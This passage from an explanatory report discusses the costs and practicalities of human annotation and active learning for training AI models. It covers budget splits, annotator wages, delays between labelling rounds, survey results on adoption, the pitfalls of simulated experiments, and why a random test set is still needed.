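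where $c$ and $d$ are numbers fitted to people's ratings of different plans. As more of the budget goes to people, another dollar of human work adds less compared with another dollar of model use. At the best split, a dollar adds the same benefit either way. The buyer therefore pays for human correction until its marginal benefit no longer covers its price, measured by the model use that the money could have bought instead. Spending on people is then

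$$p_1x_1=\frac{c}{c+d}\,m.$$

The fitted exponents were 1.94 for people and 2.05 for the model, so about 49% of the budget should go to people. If a correction costs 6.25 cents and a model attempt costs 8 cents, $100 split this way buys about 780 corrections and 640 attempts. If the price of a correction doubled, people's share would still be $49, but it would buy half as many corrections.

That fixed share follows from the formula Cai and colleagues chose, so it isn't evidence about how a real project should divide its money. The formula also gives no benefit to a plan that uses only people. Yet users gave such a plan a satisfaction score of 86.4, compared with 81.6 for the model working alone, though only five users rated each plan.

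On a set of simple equation problems, a person working alone cost 12.5 cents per problem and got 93.2% right. Human correction combined with majority voting cost 50.5 cents per problem and got 94.1% right. Six model attempts accounted for 48 of those cents, and the person for 2.5. Halving the share of problems that people checked, from 40% to 20%, saved just over one cent per problem.

Cai and colleagues priced the person at $7.50 an hour, which they gave as the American minimum wage. With their other figures unchanged, the person alone and the combined system would cost the same at $36 an hour. At $50 an hour, the median for AI training work, the person alone would cost about 83 cents and the combined system about 65 cents.

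### Waiting between rounds

A labelling loop can't select its next examples until the model has been trained on the last ones. The extra computing time for selection may matter little, since even the 20-fold slowdown in *Random Is Hard to Beat* added only about three minutes per round. Retraining a large model and scheduling people can take much longer.

Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a newsletter article from the time of Llama 3.1, describes how a team at the AI company Hugging Face bought human preference data in weekly batches over six weeks. The team used the first weeks for calibration and hoped the model would improve by the fourth or fifth, but the improvement was too small to matter. The team still had to collect the remaining labels, on answers from models it had little confidence in. Developers also had to book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead,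 so they couldn't simply pause the work when training ran late.

If ten experts earn $86 an hour and the developer pays them to wait one hour in each of ten rounds, the waiting costs $8,600, which is more than the largest saving in the table above. Freelance annotators may bear the cost themselves. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a writer who joined a Mercor project whose tasks each took several hours. The project stopped without warning two days later, and a manager cancelled it within days.

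Annotators can keep working while the next version of a model trains if they label a batch chosen by the previous version. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that run labelling, training and scoring in parallel for this reason. But the selection is then slightly out of date, so annotators may label some examples that the new version can already handle.

### Who uses active learning

Romberg and colleagues surveyed people in language technology about these obstacles from December 2024 to January 2025. Of the 144 respondents, 138 had at some point lacked labelled data, and 63 (44%) had used active learning. The share in the field is probably lower, because the researchers personally invited 601 people who had published on the subject. Most respondents worked in universities, and Europe was over-represented.

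Among respondents who had not chosen active learning, 49% said they lacked the expertise, 37% expected setup to take too much work, and 32% said they lacked suitable tools or didn't know of any. A quarter had never heard of it. Only 14% doubted that it worked at all, and 12% found it hard to estimate the benefit in advance, an estimate needed for a break-even calculation.

Among survey respondents who had used active learning, hard annotation cases were the most commonly reported difficulty. Waiting was a smaller problem than in a similar survey from 2009, and more than half would accept a one-day delay between rounds. But people who run projects may tolerate delays better than annotators who are paid by the hour.

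Respondents thought 91% of the survey's 33 recent projects with human annotators were successful, but that active learning had been effective in only 67%. They would use it again in 28 of the 33 cases. These answers are encouraging, but they are impressions rather than comparisons with a random baseline.

### What simulated experiments leave out

Researchers who simulate the annotator can start again at little cost, but Margatina and Aletras point out that a practitioner gets only one try. The practitioner can retrain a model that turns out badly, but can't recover the money already spent on labels.

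A researcher comparing five selection rules over ten rounds, on five datasets and with five random starts, has to train 1,250 models. Few teams can adjust the training settings for each model, so most use the same settings throughout. A practitioner running a single loop can tune these settings, and a different rule might then perform best.

Simulation can make selection look less useful than it is. The creators of published datasets often remove examples on which annotators disagreed. The remaining examples may be so uniform that any subset works about as well as any other. Other datasets contain wrong labels and nonsensical examples, which an uncertainty rule tends to pick. A real team could discard these, but a simulated annotator supplies the stored label anyway. Margatina and Aletras describe one study in which uncertainty rules did poorly at first but beat random selection after researchers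 removed such outliers.

Simulation can also make a selection rule look better than it would in real use. Researchers often start with a balanced mix of labels, which they could not arrange if the labels were really unknown. Their test examples usually come from the same period as the training examples, whereas the requests a deployed system receives change over time.

For long reasoning, simulation may be more likely to overstate the value of selection than to understate it, because experts' time and accuracy vary so much between easy and hard cases. Margatina and Aletras hypothesize that simulation more often understates this value, but they are considering language tasks in general, many much simpler than checking a proof.

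### When the model changes

Developers often replace models but keep their datasets for years. A dataset selected using one model reflects what that model found difficult, which may not be what its successor needs to learn. Margatina and Aletras report a 2019 study by Lowell and colleagues in which a model could learn more from a random set than from one selected by a different type of model. Zhang and colleagues cite several cases where changing the model made the gain from selection negligible or negative. A smaller model distilled from the final one (trained to imitate it) worked better as a selector.

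The result of the break-even calculation can reverse if the selected labels are worth no more to the next model than the same number of random ones. A developer who bought 10,000 random labels could reuse them all, while one who bought 3,850 selected labels would need another 6,150. At $1 each, these would cost as much as selection saved in the best case.

Labels selected for one model can still be useful for training another. The PRM800K labels were useful when Alibaba's researchers trained a different model on them, though there was no random set of human labels for comparison.

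A selected dataset is also unfit for measuring performance. Most of PRM800K's solutions are wrong because the selection rule favoured wrong ones, so the share of correct solutions is a poor estimate of how often the generator was right. A new model can also outscore the old one on selected examples merely because those examples were chosen for the old model's weaknesses.

Developers therefore need a test set drawn at random from the problems they care about and never used for training. With 500 solutions and an accuracy of about 80%, the margin of error is roughly 3.5 percentage points either way. At $125 per solution, that test set costs $62,500, and the selection rule can't reduce the number of solutions it needs.
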